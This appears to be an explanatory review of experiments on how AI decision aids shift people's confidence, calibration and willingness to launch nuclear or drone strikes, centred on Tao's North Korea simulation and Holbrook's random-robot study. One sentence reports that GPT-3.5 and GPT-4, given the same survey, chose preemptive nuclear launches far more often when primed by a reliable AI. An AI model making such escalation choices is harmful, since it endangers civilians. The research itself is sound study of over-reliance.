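# How AI Recommendations Affect Confidence and Calibration in Crisis Experiments

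## What would it mean for AI advice to raise certainty but not accuracy?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) systems called decision aids to sort sensor data, flag possible threats and suggest responses, while a person makes the final decision. Political scientists and psychologists study these aids by putting people into a simulated crisis, giving them advice from an AI, and recording what they then believe and choose. Good advice should make people both surer of their judgement and more often right. Advice that only made them surer would be dangerous, because a leader who feels certain has less reason to wait or check.

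The concern is most pressing in nuclear warning, where there is hardly any time to check. QOSHE's *When it comes to nukes and AI* estimates that a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. Once officers have confirmed the launch and briefed the president, perhaps two or three minutes remain to decide whether to retaliate. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's AI could bring about a nuclear war with people nominally in charge, even if no machine launches a weapon or recommends a strike. Warnings, images and reports can now reach leaders faster than they can digest them. In their hypothetical exercise, an AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and an official who is uncertain but worried sees possible preparations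 in the movement. The official's conclusion may be wrong even though the detection is accurate.

In *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, Calabria (2026) predicts that AI will weaken deterrence by "instilling overconfidence in decision-makers, especially during crises". His example is a leader who comes to believe that an enemy's forces are more vulnerable to a first strike than they are, and is therefore readier to order one. He thinks better software would not necessarily help, because a system that makes fewer routine errors may also be more convincing when it does mislead. In *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, Yarhi-Milo (2026) fears that AI could repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis".

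Leaders could be overconfident long before AI advisers existed. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026) lists overconfidence among four biases that shape the decisions of leaders in new nuclear powers. Another is the illusion of validity, the feeling that a judgement must be right because the evidence fits together into a good story. To show that AI advice adds to overconfidence, a researcher therefore has to show that people with an AI are more overconfident than similar people without one.

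### Why the evidence comes from simulations

Real incidents rarely allow that comparison. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated through the US military in spring 2026, during the American war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, a fuller summary of the CNN story, says that armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely. They found that an analyst had used a chatbot, which misidentified the cargo, and had then used AI again to put the result into the standard format of an official intelligence report.

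The story is disturbing and fits the experts' fear well. But to learn from it whether the AI raised anyone's certainty, a researcher would need to know how sure the officers were before and after they read the report, and what similar officers would have concluded from the same evidence without a chatbot. The facts of the case are also incomplete, since CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Nuclear attacks are even harder to study in the field because there is no set of past cases in which an AI warned a president, rightly or wrongly.

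In a simulation, the researcher decides what is true, chooses what the AI will say, and randomly assigns people to receive the advice or go without it. Any difference between the groups beyond chance is then due to the advice. But simulations are less realistic than actual crises, because participants know that nobody will die and most of them have never commanded anything. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, defend their use of ordinary adults by arguing that fairly junior personnel, rather than White House elites, would identify aircraft with a decision aid. That defence is reasonable for identification tasks but much weaker for a study of whether a head of state would launch.

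### Four meanings of confidence

Researchers use the word "confidence" for at least four things, and a finding about one can easily be mistaken for a finding about another. For example, a radar operator may have to judge whether an approaching aircraft is hostile or friendly. Her decision confidence is how sure she is that her answer about this particular aircraft is right, say 80%. Her self-confidence is how good she thinks she is at identifying aircraft in general. Her confidence in the aid is how highly she thinks of the software on her console. Stated AI confidence is the certainty the software displays, whether as "hostile, 92%" or just "hostile" with no qualification, regardless of what she makes of it.

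The difference between self-confidence and confidence in an AI matters because the two can push behaviour in opposite directions. Horowitz and Kahn predict that a decision aid will influence people less if they are more confident in their own ability at the task, and that people will rely on the aid more if they are more confident in it. They also cite a 2022 experiment by Chong and colleagues, in which low self-confidence made people more willing to accept AI advice. People in that experiment often blamed themselves for a bad AI's mistakes and kept relying on it.

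They further divide confidence in the aid into trust and a narrower sense of confidence, using a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Trust is an active choice based on knowledge or shared experience, as when an operator has worked with a system for a year. Confidence in the narrower sense is based on norms, institutions and benchmarks, as when an operator has never used the system but has read that it passed its tests. An experimenter can change this narrower confidence with a one-sentence description of the system's reliability, which is one reason it is easier to study.

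A threat estimate, the probability a person gives to an attack or to a target being hostile, also differs from these measures, and it can rise while decision confidence falls. Suppose a warning officer puts the chance of an attack at 10%. If she has to answer "attack" or "no attack", she says "no attack" and is 90% sure of it. An AI warning then moves her threat estimate to 50%. She is now far more alarmed but only 50% sure of either answer. Had the warning moved her estimate to 95%, she would be both more alarmed and more certain than before. A study that reports only a higher threat estimate shows that the advice worried people, but readers need the starting and final estimates to tell whether anyone became more certain.

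### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

Calibration is the match between a person's stated confidence and how often that person is right at that level of confidence. If the radar operator says "70% sure" on a hundred occasions, she is well calibrated at that level when about seventy of the answers are right. (Writers on military AI also speak of "calibrated trust", by which they mean relying on a system about as much as its strengths and limits warrant. That is a related idea and a different measurement.)

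Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds the share of correct answers. It is a cruder measure than calibration because someone who is far too sure on hard cases and far too unsure on easy ones can score zero.

Discrimination is how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An operator who says "70%" every time and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence is useless for deciding which of her answers to double-check. One simple measure of discrimination is average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong ones, which is zero for this operator.

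The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, combines these properties in one number:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the confidence, from 0 to 1, that a person states in judgement $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the judgement is right and 0 if it is wrong. For threat estimates, $p_i$ is the probability of an attack and $o_i$ is 1 if there was one and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A person who is always certain and always right scores 0, and a person who says "50%" every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. Squaring penalizes confident errors more heavily, so a wrong answer at 60% confidence adds 0.36 to the sum, while a wrong answer at 90% adds 0.81.

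Suppose an officer makes 100 judgements without help, states 70% confidence each time, and gets 70 right. The 70 right answers each add $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$, and the 30 wrong ones each add $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$. The total is 21, so the Brier score is 0.21. She then makes 100 more judgements of the same difficulty with AI advice, states 80% confidence each time, and gets 60 right. The right answers each add 0.04 and the wrong ones 0.64, for a total of 28 and a Brier score of 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by stating 50% every time.

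| Case | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0.21 |
| Aided, accuracy falls | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0.28 |
| Aided, accuracy rises | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 0.16 |

When someone states the same confidence $c$ every time and is right a share $a$ of the time, the score reduces to $(c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$. In the second row, the score worsened by 0.07, of which 0.04 comes from the gap between how sure she was and how often she was right, and 0.03 comes from the loss of accuracy itself. Teaching her to state lower confidence would remove only the 0.04.

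The second row shows confidence inflation, a rise in confidence without a matching rise in accuracy. Her confidence also rose by ten points in the third row, but there the rise was justified. A researcher who recorded only confidence could not tell the two rows apart.

The third row can easily arise under ordinary assumptions. Suppose the officer alone is right in 70 of 100 cases and the AI alone in 80, each question has two possible answers, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right in 56 cases and both are wrong in 6, so they agree in 62. When they agree, their answer is right 90% of the time (56 of 62), so she should be much surer than she was. In the other 38 cases, the AI is right 24 times, or 63%, so she should switch to its answer but with less confidence. If she did this, she would be right in 80 cases and 80% confident on average. Her discrimination would also improve because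 she would state 90% on some calls and 63% on others. Her Brier score would be about 0.14, compared with 0.16 if she stated 80% on every call.

If the AI merely repeats the officer's own view, as Yarhi-Milo worries, it agrees with her in all 100 cases, but she is still right in only 70. Its agreement therefore carries no information about whether she is right, and no longer justifies any extra certainty.

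Useful AI aids are plausible in early warning. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. She also describes comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with known missile signatures, and searching sensor readings for patterns that suggest a faulty instrument. An officer might be right to become more certain that an alarm was false if such a system had found a broken sensor.

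Advice that raises confidence but not accuracy can improve calibration when people start out underconfident. Someone who is 60% confident but right 70% of the time, for example, becomes better calibrated if advice raises her confidence to 70% and leaves her accuracy unchanged. A change in confidence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the level it started from.

### Threats have a truth and choices mostly don't

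All of these measures require a known correct answer. A threat assessment has one, at least in principle, because a missile is either in the air or not and an aircraft is either hostile or friendly. In a simulation, the researcher decides the answer beforehand. Some threat questions are harder to settle. Agahi points out that an AI may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context needed to tell whether it is a genuine threat. An experimenter who wants to score judgements of intent has to write the adversary's intent into the scenario.

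Measuring calibration takes many different cases, even when researchers know whether an attack occurred in each one. Suppose a participant puts the chance of an attack at 30% and no attack comes. This doesn't show that her estimate was wrong, since events with a 30% chance usually don't happen. Only a long run of such estimates would show whether attacks came about three times in ten. Adding participants doesn't solve this if they all judge the same scenario, because their estimates are all checked against the same event. In one nuclear simulation, for example, an AI predicts an attack that the other evidence does not support. A researcher who uses a single warning like this can show that the AI changed people's threat estimates and can argue that the evidence gave no reason for the change, but can't measure how well calibrated those estimates were.

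Accuracy is harder to judge for escalation choices. Slovic and Lin's *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes survey experiments with nearly 3,000 US participants. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no further American troop deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6% among those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% among those told it would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, while total support for using either rose to 40%, mostly for the smaller one.

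The casualty figures can't establish which answer was correct, because the choice also depends on how much weight a person gives to foreign civilians, to soldiers and to the precedent of nuclear use. Nobody could check the answer against events either, since a leader who strikes never learns what would have followed from holding back. The researchers could show that people's choices shifted with the options they were offered, which is inconsistent whichever answer was correct. Slovic and Lin also conclude that more accurate information from an AI would not, by itself, lead people to give the suffering behind the numbers its proper weight.

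For this reason, a finding that AI advice makes people surer about whether to strike is different from a finding that it makes them overconfident. If the advice makes a participant 80% confident in a decision to escalate, up from 60%, she is surer, which may be bad because people act when they are sure. Calling her overconfident means claiming that she is right less often than she thinks, and usually no fact would make that claim true or false. But players can be overconfident about the factual beliefs behind a choice. One such belief, in Calabria's example, is that a first strike would disable the enemy's missiles. The designer of a war game can decide in advance whether it would, so a player's confidence in that belief can be too high.

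### Judgement, advice, judgement again

In the standard experiment, a participant looks at the evidence, gives a first answer and rates her confidence in it. She then sees the advice, gives a final answer and rates her confidence again. The researcher randomly varies whether the advice comes from an AI or a human, whether it is right, and whether it comes with a statement of how certain the system is. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) used the same order of judgment, advice and reassessment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers.

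Because every step is recorded, the researcher can compare each participant's accuracy and confidence before and after the advice, separately for cases in which the AI agreed or disagreed with her and in which it was right or wrong. A good version also has a control group that takes a second look without any advice, because people may become more confident just from looking twice. One weakness of the design is that participants may defend the first answer they gave. An operator who sees the AI's label before forming a view could behave quite differently.

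Many studies record much less than this. The most common shortcut is the switching rate, the share of first judgements that people change after receiving advice. It measures influence cleanly but leaves out most of what matters for certainty. Suppose the AI agrees with 70 of 100 participants' first answers, and 15 of the other 30 participants switch. The switching rate is 15%, but it doesn't measure how the advice affected the 70 who heard agreement. They had no reason to switch, yet they are the people whom the advice is most likely to have made surer. One of them could have gone from 55% to 95% confident in a wrong answer, and the switching rate would be the same. Of the 15 who disagreed with the AI and kept their answers, some may have dismissed the advice while others may have gained a healthy doubt, and the rate doesn't distinguish between them. Unless the researcher also reports which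 answers were correct, a switch from right to wrong counts the same as a switch from wrong to right.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Much of the military research uses switching to study two ways of misjudging an aid. One is automation bias, which means relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues divide it into errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, in which they act on its wrong guidance. In 2003, failures in the US Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn recount that the units involved had an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

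Algorithm aversion is rejecting an algorithm's advice even though the algorithm is accurate enough to justify following it. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification.

A person who strongly over-relies on a system can't also be averse to it. But Kahn and colleagues note that someone without automation bias isn't necessarily averse to the system, because she may be using it as intended. Making a system more accurate doesn't eliminate over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

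Both concepts concern reliance, which does not always match confidence. A crew may follow a system because procedure requires it, despite private doubts. A commander may reach her own conclusion, hear the AI agree, and become much surer without having relied on it for the answer. Both definitions are also hard to apply to a single accident because they contain the word "warrants". The officer who is right 70% of the time does best to switch whenever she disagrees with an AI that is right 80% of the time. She will still be wrong in 14 of those 38 cases, and each would look like automation bias to an investigator who saw only that case. With an AI that is right 60% of the time, the same habit of switching is automation bias, because her own first answer is right in 28 of the 46 cases where they disagree.

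## What do people do when an AI predicts a nuclear attack that the other evidence does not support?

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. Sunlight on clouds had triggered a false alarm, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, but Petrov couldn't have known that at the time. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, attributes his doubt to his understanding of nuclear strategy. He expected a real American strike to be massive, and the system showed only a few missiles. The Stanley Center thinks another officer might well have believed the alarm, and that officers used to good automated advice may question it less than Petrov did.

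Tao (2024), in *AI-nuclear integration*, summarised an undergraduate thesis in which an AI told 113 people that a nuclear attack was likely, while the warning data they could read for themselves looked fairly calm. Tao posted the summary on the Effective Altruism Forum on 27 April 2024, before publishing the thesis in any journal. The post gives only a first name, but the author is almost certainly Tao Burga, a fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), whose IAPS profile, *Tao Burga*, mentions an honours thesis at Brown University on the same subject.

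The comparison with Petrov's case is imperfect. His satellites indicated that missiles were already in flight, so other sensors could confirm or refute the warning within minutes. The AI in the simulation predicted an attack that had not started. A participant who struck first to prevent it could never find out whether it would have happened.

### Five crises with North Korea

Every participant read about five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators. The indicators ranged from reassuring, such as a report of no abnormalities, to alarming, such as a sudden near-silence in communications, which could mean that North Korea had moved to more secure channels to prepare an attack. Participants had 105 seconds per crisis, or about four seconds per indicator, to read the indicators, estimate the threat from 0 to 100%, and decide whether to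 launch a preemptive nuclear strike.

The first four crises came in random order and served as training. After each one, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. This gave them some idea of how good their own judgement was and, if they had an AI, how good the AI's was.

One group had no AI. The other two also saw a risk assessment, which Tao presented as the output of a language model with extra training on military and nuclear-security data. Tao had manipulated the assessments to control when they differed from the indicators. Participants believed that the AI had used the same 25 indicators they could see, so they had no reason to attribute a disagreement to secret intelligence.

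In one of the AI groups, the AI's assessment roughly matched the outcome in all four training crises. In the other, the AI failed once, when it assigned a plainly unreasonable high risk to a low-risk crisis.

In the fifth crisis, which was the test, the indicators looked low-risk, but the AI estimated a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a preemptive strike. Tao measured automation bias as the difference in launches between people who had the consistently reliable AI and people who had no AI.

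### Eight extra launches

| Group | People | Launched | Share | Threat estimates compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 34 | 3 | 8.8% | – |
| AI right in all four training crises | 35 | 11 | 31.4% | Significantly higher |
| AI wrong in one training crisis | 44 | 4 | 9.1% | No significant difference |

The head counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and the total of 113 people that Tao reports. If everyone answered the fifth crisis, 11 of 35, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44 are the only counts that match all three percentages with group sizes that add up to 113. A standard chi-square test on 3 of 34 and 4 of 44 also gives the same p-value, 0.967, that Tao reports for the comparison between the group without an AI and the group that saw the AI fail. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups were the same.)

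The main result depends on about eight people. Eleven of the 35 people with the reliable AI launched, compared with the three or so who would have launched at the rate of the group without an AI. The same chi-square test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between the groups. If two of the eleven had not launched, it would have been about 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from roughly 3 to 40 percentage points. The reliable AI probably did make people more willing to launch, but "more than three times as many" is a very rough estimate of the effect.

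Most people with the reliable AI (24 of 35) still refused to strike, although it had been right every time and was now recommending an attack. The three launches without any AI show that some people found the supposedly calm indicators alarming enough by themselves.

Threat estimates followed the same pattern as launches. People with the reliable AI gave significantly higher estimates than people without an AI, but people who had seen the AI fail did not. Tao's summary gives no group averages in its text, so a reader can't tell whether the reliable AI raised a typical estimate by, say, 10 percentage points or 40.

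Tao also ran the survey on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two long-superseded language models. Both launched far more often with the reliable AI than without it. Computer Weekly covered a 2026 King's College study of newer models. Neither set of model results shows how people use AI advice.

### From an estimate to a launch

Tao used logistic regression, which models the probability of a yes-or-no choice, to predict launch decisions from threat estimates. The human participants mostly launched when their estimate was above about 61% and mostly held back when it was below. The AI's estimate was 67%, only six points above that cut-off. A participant who adopted the AI's estimate outright would exceed the cut-off, but one who gave much weight to her own reading of the calm indicators would not.

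A simple model shows how much weight the AI would need. Suppose a participant would put the chance of an attack at $s$ from the indicators alone, and then averages this with the AI's 67%, giving the AI a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{new estimate} = w \times 67\% + (1-w)\times s$$

She reaches the 61% cut-off when

$$w = \frac{61 - s}{67 - s}$$

The starting values below are illustrative, because Tao did not ask the AI groups for an estimate before showing them the AI's. If a participant reads the indicators as a 20% chance of attack, she has to give the AI's estimate a weight of 41/47, or about 0.87, and set aside almost all of her own judgement. If she reads them as 50%, the weight is 11/17, or about 0.65, which still favours the AI's estimate over her own.

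Instead of averaging, a participant could treat the AI's assessment as separate evidence that roughly doubles the odds of an attack, since 67% corresponds to odds of about two to one. If she started at 20%, or odds of one to four, doubling the odds would bring her to about 34%, far short of the cut-off. If she started at 50%, she would end at 67% and cross it. Strictly, she shouldn't count the AI's view as separate evidence at all, because it came from indicators she had already read. Under either model, a person who found the indicators calm would launch only if she more or less replaced her own view with the AI's.

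She may never have formed a view of her own. At four seconds per indicator, the quickest way to finish was to skim the list and copy the AI's number, which would have worked well in all four training crises. The weight on the AI's number would then be close to 1 because she had no estimate of her own to average it with.

The eight extra launches could also have come from people who were already near the cut-off. If several participants in each group read the indicators as a 50% or 55% risk, the AI had to push these worried people only slightly, rather than lead calm people to abandon their reading. Telling the two explanations apart would require each participant's estimate before and after the advice, but Tao's participants answered only once per crisis.

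The cut-off is only approximate, because it comes from a curve fitted to many people's decisions and individuals differed. Threat estimates predicted launches well. In a random pairing of a decision to launch with a decision to hold back, the launch had the higher estimate more than 94% of the time. But a rule based on the estimate alone classified 89.2% of the human decisions correctly. If the regression covered all 565 decisions that 113 people made in five crises, about 61 went against the rule. That is several times the number of extra launches in the test, so some of the eight may have launched at estimates well below 61%.

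The AI's recommendation could explain such launches. Participants in the test received the AI's 67% threat estimate together with a recommendation to launch. A participant might have put the risk at 45% and still launched because the AI recommended it. She would then have been following the recommendation more than acting on a belief about North Korea, and a better threat estimate would not have prevented the launch. Tao could have separated the two effects by giving some participants only the estimate and others only the recommendation.

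### More alarmed and possibly less sure

The reliable AI raised threat estimates. Tao's summary reports no separate rating of how sure participants were of their decisions, but the threat estimates give some indirect information about whether the AI also raised their confidence.

Suppose the participant who starts at 20% ends at the 61% cut-off. She was 80% sure that there would be no attack and is now 61% sure that there will be one, so she is much readier to launch but less sure of her answer. Even if she adopts the AI's 67% estimate, by launching she accepts a one-in-three chance of starting a nuclear war when no attack was coming. Anyone who starts below 39% and ends at the cut-off also becomes less certain. The participant who starts at 50% becomes more certain, because she had no view either way and now leans towards an attack.

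People in this simulation could have launched while still in considerable doubt, so the launches don't necessarily show confidence inflation. A leader who would launch at an estimate of 61% can be dangerous without feeling certain, although the usual fear is that an AI will make leaders certain. If people did launch in doubt, making the AI's advice less confident would help only to the extent that it kept their estimates below the level at which they would launch.

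Threat estimates don't always show how confident participants are in their decisions. A participant may put the chance of an attack at 61% and still feel completely sure that striking is the right choice, perhaps because she thinks that even a 30% risk of losing an American city would justify it. An experimenter would have to ask both how likely she thinks an attack is and how confident she is in her decision.

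### One ending cannot test calibration

Tao's result is good evidence that advice can change what people conclude. But the test used a single warning, so it can't show how well calibrated they were.

Suppose the AI moves a participant's estimate of the probability of an attack from 20% to 61%. If the scenario ends without an attack, her contribution to the Brier score, where lower is better, rises from 0.04 to 0.37. If it ends with an attack, her contribution falls from 0.64 to 0.15. The designer's choice of ending therefore determines whether the change makes her look more or less accurate.

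The evidence in the scenario, not its ending, is therefore the reason to think the launches were mistaken. The indicators looked low-risk, and the AI had no other information, which supports Tao's description of the AI as failing in the test. But this reasoning depends on the designer's view of how 25 indicators add up, and three people without an AI disagreed strongly enough to launch.

The four training crises had known outcomes, so Tao could use the 452 threat estimates participants gave for them to compare Brier scores between the groups. People with the reliable AI would probably score well, but mostly because Tao had designed it to be roughly right. The comparison would show whether people benefited from good advice. It would show little about how often people are right when they say "70%", because there were only four separate events to check their estimates against.

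Participants faced the same difficulty when they judged the AI, and Tao describes their feedback as a noisy signal. Participants could learn from four outcomes that the AI was not hopeless, but they couldn't tell whether attacks happened about two-thirds of the time when it gave a 67% chance.

How much of the reliance was unjustified is also debatable. Someone who has watched a system succeed four times, and believes it learned from military data, has a reason to raise her estimate when it predicts an attack, because it may have detected a dangerous combination of signals that she missed. Some movement towards 67% was therefore reasonable. Moving almost the whole way is harder to defend, because four successes are weak grounds for a nuclear strike when one's own reading of the same evidence suggests little danger.

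### Would a human adviser have had the same effect?

None of Tao's groups received advice from a person. Tao acknowledges that participants might have followed a credible human's risk assessment just as readily, in which case "automation bias" would be the wrong name for what happened. The difference between 31.4% and 8.8% is an effect of receiving advice from an apparently reliable source, and may or may not depend on that source being an AI.

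Horowitz and Kahn avoided this problem in their aircraft-identification experiment by giving some participants suggestions from an AI and others suggestions from a human analyst, with wording that was identical except for the source. Tao's simulation could have done the same by adding a fourth group, advised by a human analyst who had been right four times and now estimated 67% and recommended a strike.

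A president never decides alone with a list of indicators, so the practical choice is usually between advice from analysts and advice from analysts who use an AI. Tao's result does not show whether people follow a mistaken AI more readily than a mistaken analyst. If they follow both equally often, an AI adds to the danger only if it makes more mistakes, makes worse ones, or its warnings reach leaders when no analyst would have raised an alarm. If they follow the AI more readily, it adds to the danger even when it makes only as many mistakes as the analyst.

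The lack of a human adviser matters less when comparing the two AI groups, because both received the same 67% figure and recommendation from the same supposed system. The groups differed in what they had seen the system do.

### What one failure changed

Among people who had seen the AI fail once, 9.1% launched, almost the same share as among people with no AI. Tao concludes that the failure "inoculated" them against automation bias and recommends including simulated failures in nuclear operators' training, but calls the evidence tentative.

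The two groups launched at similar rates (3 of 34 people and 4 of 44), but with samples this small, the true rates could differ by about 14 percentage points in either direction. People who had seen a failure launched less often than those who had seen only successes (4 of 44 against 11 of 35, p ≈ 0.01). But the AI may still have had some influence on them that the study was too small to detect.

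Keeping count of the AI's successes and failures wouldn't explain such a large drop. In an invented example, a participant begins by thinking that the AI is equally likely to be a good one, right 80% of the time, or a mediocre one, right 60% of the time. After four successes, she should put the chance that it is the good one at 76% and the chance that it will be right next time at about 75%. After three successes and a failure, those figures should be 54% and about 71%. One miss in four should therefore lower her confidence in the AI's next answer by only about four percentage points.

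The kind of failure probably mattered more. The AI had raised a false alarm when the indicators were calm, and it did so again in the test. People who remembered the first false alarm had a specific reason to distrust the second. The other AI group had seen four successes but probably no case in which the AI and the indicators clearly disagreed, so its record gave them little basis for deciding which to believe when that happened. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) raises the same worry about real warning systems, arguing that leaders will lack data on how a system performs in a crisis and that adequate performance in peacetime may lull them into trusting it anyway.

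Tao's test can't distinguish people who became more careful from people who started ignoring the AI, because both would have held back when the AI was wrong. If the AI gave a correct warning that the indicators only weakly supported, careful people would look again, while the others would dismiss it. The test included no such warning, so the training might have replaced automation bias with algorithm aversion. Missing a real attack is also a serious failure for a nuclear power, although a false alarm that leads to a first strike may well be worse.

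### From survey participants to nuclear commanders

Few of the 113 participants resembled the people who would make these decisions. Their average age was 27, and 68% reported no significant relevant expertise. Only 7%, about eight people, claimed significant knowledge of nuclear security, and 9% had a military affiliation.

Tao lists reasons why real commanders might rely on an AI less than these participants did. If people follow an AI mainly to save effort, they should make more effort when millions of lives are at stake. Senior decision-makers may be more sceptical of AI, and some evidence suggests they are more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. Survey participants could only strike or not strike, but a government could also put its forces on alert, call the other side or wait for better information. Some of the eleven who launched might have preferred one of these. However,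 an adversary could see a raised alert level as preparation for an attack and raise its own, which would then seem to confirm the AI's warning.

Other differences could make reliance on the AI worse in a real crisis. Stress and time pressure impair people's judgement. A working system might analyse thousands of indicators, too many for anyone to check, whereas participants could read all 25. An officer might also have seen the system perform well for years, rather than in four short exercises, and so find a failure hard to imagine.

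The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) provides contrary evidence from a setting like the Stanley Center's scenario, in which officials encounter AI inside nuclear command. The study drew on interviews, panel discussions and a tabletop exercise with experts. Perhaps its most pronounced finding was how much participants discounted information from AI decision aids. A tabletop exercise doesn't measure the effect of advice against a control group, so it can't refute Tao's result, but it does make it risky to assume that officials would defer to an AI as often as Tao's participants did. The two findings may also be compatible, because Tao's participants followed the AI after coming to trust it over four crises, and people who have never seen a system succeed have less reason to believe it.

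In a real crisis, an AI's warning might also change the other evidence. In the simulation, the 25 indicators were fixed, so a participant could keep treating them as a reason to doubt the AI. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* warns that biased instructions for collecting data can create a feedback loop that reinforces existing fears, and cites VRYAN, a Soviet effort in the 1980s to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, as a precedent. If an AI's warning leads analysts to look for signs of an attack, they will probably find some. The next official would then see indicators that agree with the AI, and would have no reason to notice that the AI's warning had shaped them.

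## Does an AI's agreement make people surer when its advice is random?

Tao's participants estimated a threat but never rated their confidence in their decisions. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked participants to rate their confidence in every judgement before and after a robot gave its opinion. The researchers knew the right answer to every question and deliberately made the robot's opinion random.

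### Friend or enemy, from memory

Participants controlled a simulated armed drone that visited 12 destinations. At each one, they saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("extremely"). After the robot agreed or disagreed, they answered and rated their confidence again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

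The robot could not process the images. It agreed with the participant's first answer in half of the trials and disagreed in the rest, regardless of which answer was correct. Participants never learned whether they had been right, so they couldn't discover that the robot was unreliable by tracking its accuracy.

Holbrook and colleagues ran the task once in a laboratory, with 135 students, and once online, with 423 American adults. The students met a life-sized humanoid robot, either in person or as a projection. The online participants saw a virtual version of the humanoid, a talking machine with cameras, or the same machine with its verdicts shown in a text box. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants switched their answers in 65% to 69% of disagreements, depending on the robot.

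| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Average confidence in first answer | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| Switched after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Confidence change: robot agreed, answer kept | +16 | +16.06 |
| Confidence change: robot disagreed, answer kept | −9.48 | −8.35 |
| Confidence change: robot disagreed, answer switched | −0.47 | +3.96 |

When the robot agreed, participants kept their answer at least about 98% of the time, and their confidence rose by 16 points in both experiments. When it disagreed, their confidence fell by an average of about 4 points in the laboratory and almost didn't change online, weighted by how often people kept or switched their answers. A robot that agreed exactly half the time therefore left people surer overall, by roughly 6 points in the laboratory and 8 online.

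Some of that overall rise could have come from answering twice, because no group answered a second time without the robot. But participants answered twice in every trial, so that can't explain the gap between agreement and disagreement, which was about 20 points in the laboratory and 16 online.

The robot also influenced the simulated strikes. When it disagreed with a participant's first identification, the participant's missile decision contradicted that identification in 61.9% of laboratory trials and 66.7% of online trials. Participants abandoned an "enemy" identification more readily than a "civilian" one, which suggests some reluctance to kill on the robot's word. Before the task, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and most reported taking the task seriously. Still, students and online volunteers are not a substitute for soldiers,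 such as the Israeli personnel in a separate targeting study.

### How far did accuracy fall?

The best-known result is a fall in accuracy from about 70% to about 50%. *Study* (2024), UC Merced's press release, reports this as the change between participants' first and final choices, which a reader would naturally take to mean all final choices.

Holbrook and colleagues report that when the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. The lower figure in each pair leaves out the half of the trials in which the robot agreed. In those trials, participants nearly always kept their first answers, so about 72% of the laboratory answers stayed right. Averaging the two halves gives about 63% correct over all laboratory trials. The robot therefore lowered the students' accuracy by about 9 percentage points, half the drop that the press release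 suggests.

The laboratory figure of 53.8% accuracy after disagreement is consistent with the rest of the data. If students had switched equally often whether they were right or wrong, a 58.3% switching rate would have left about 46% of answers correct after disagreement and 59% over all trials. (Accuracy can fall below 50% here because a robot that contradicts someone who is right 72% of the time is wrong 72% of the time.) To reach 53.8%, the students must have abandoned about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. Holbrook and colleagues' regression also shows that people gave up wrong answers more readily, and it implies a difference of almost exactly this size.

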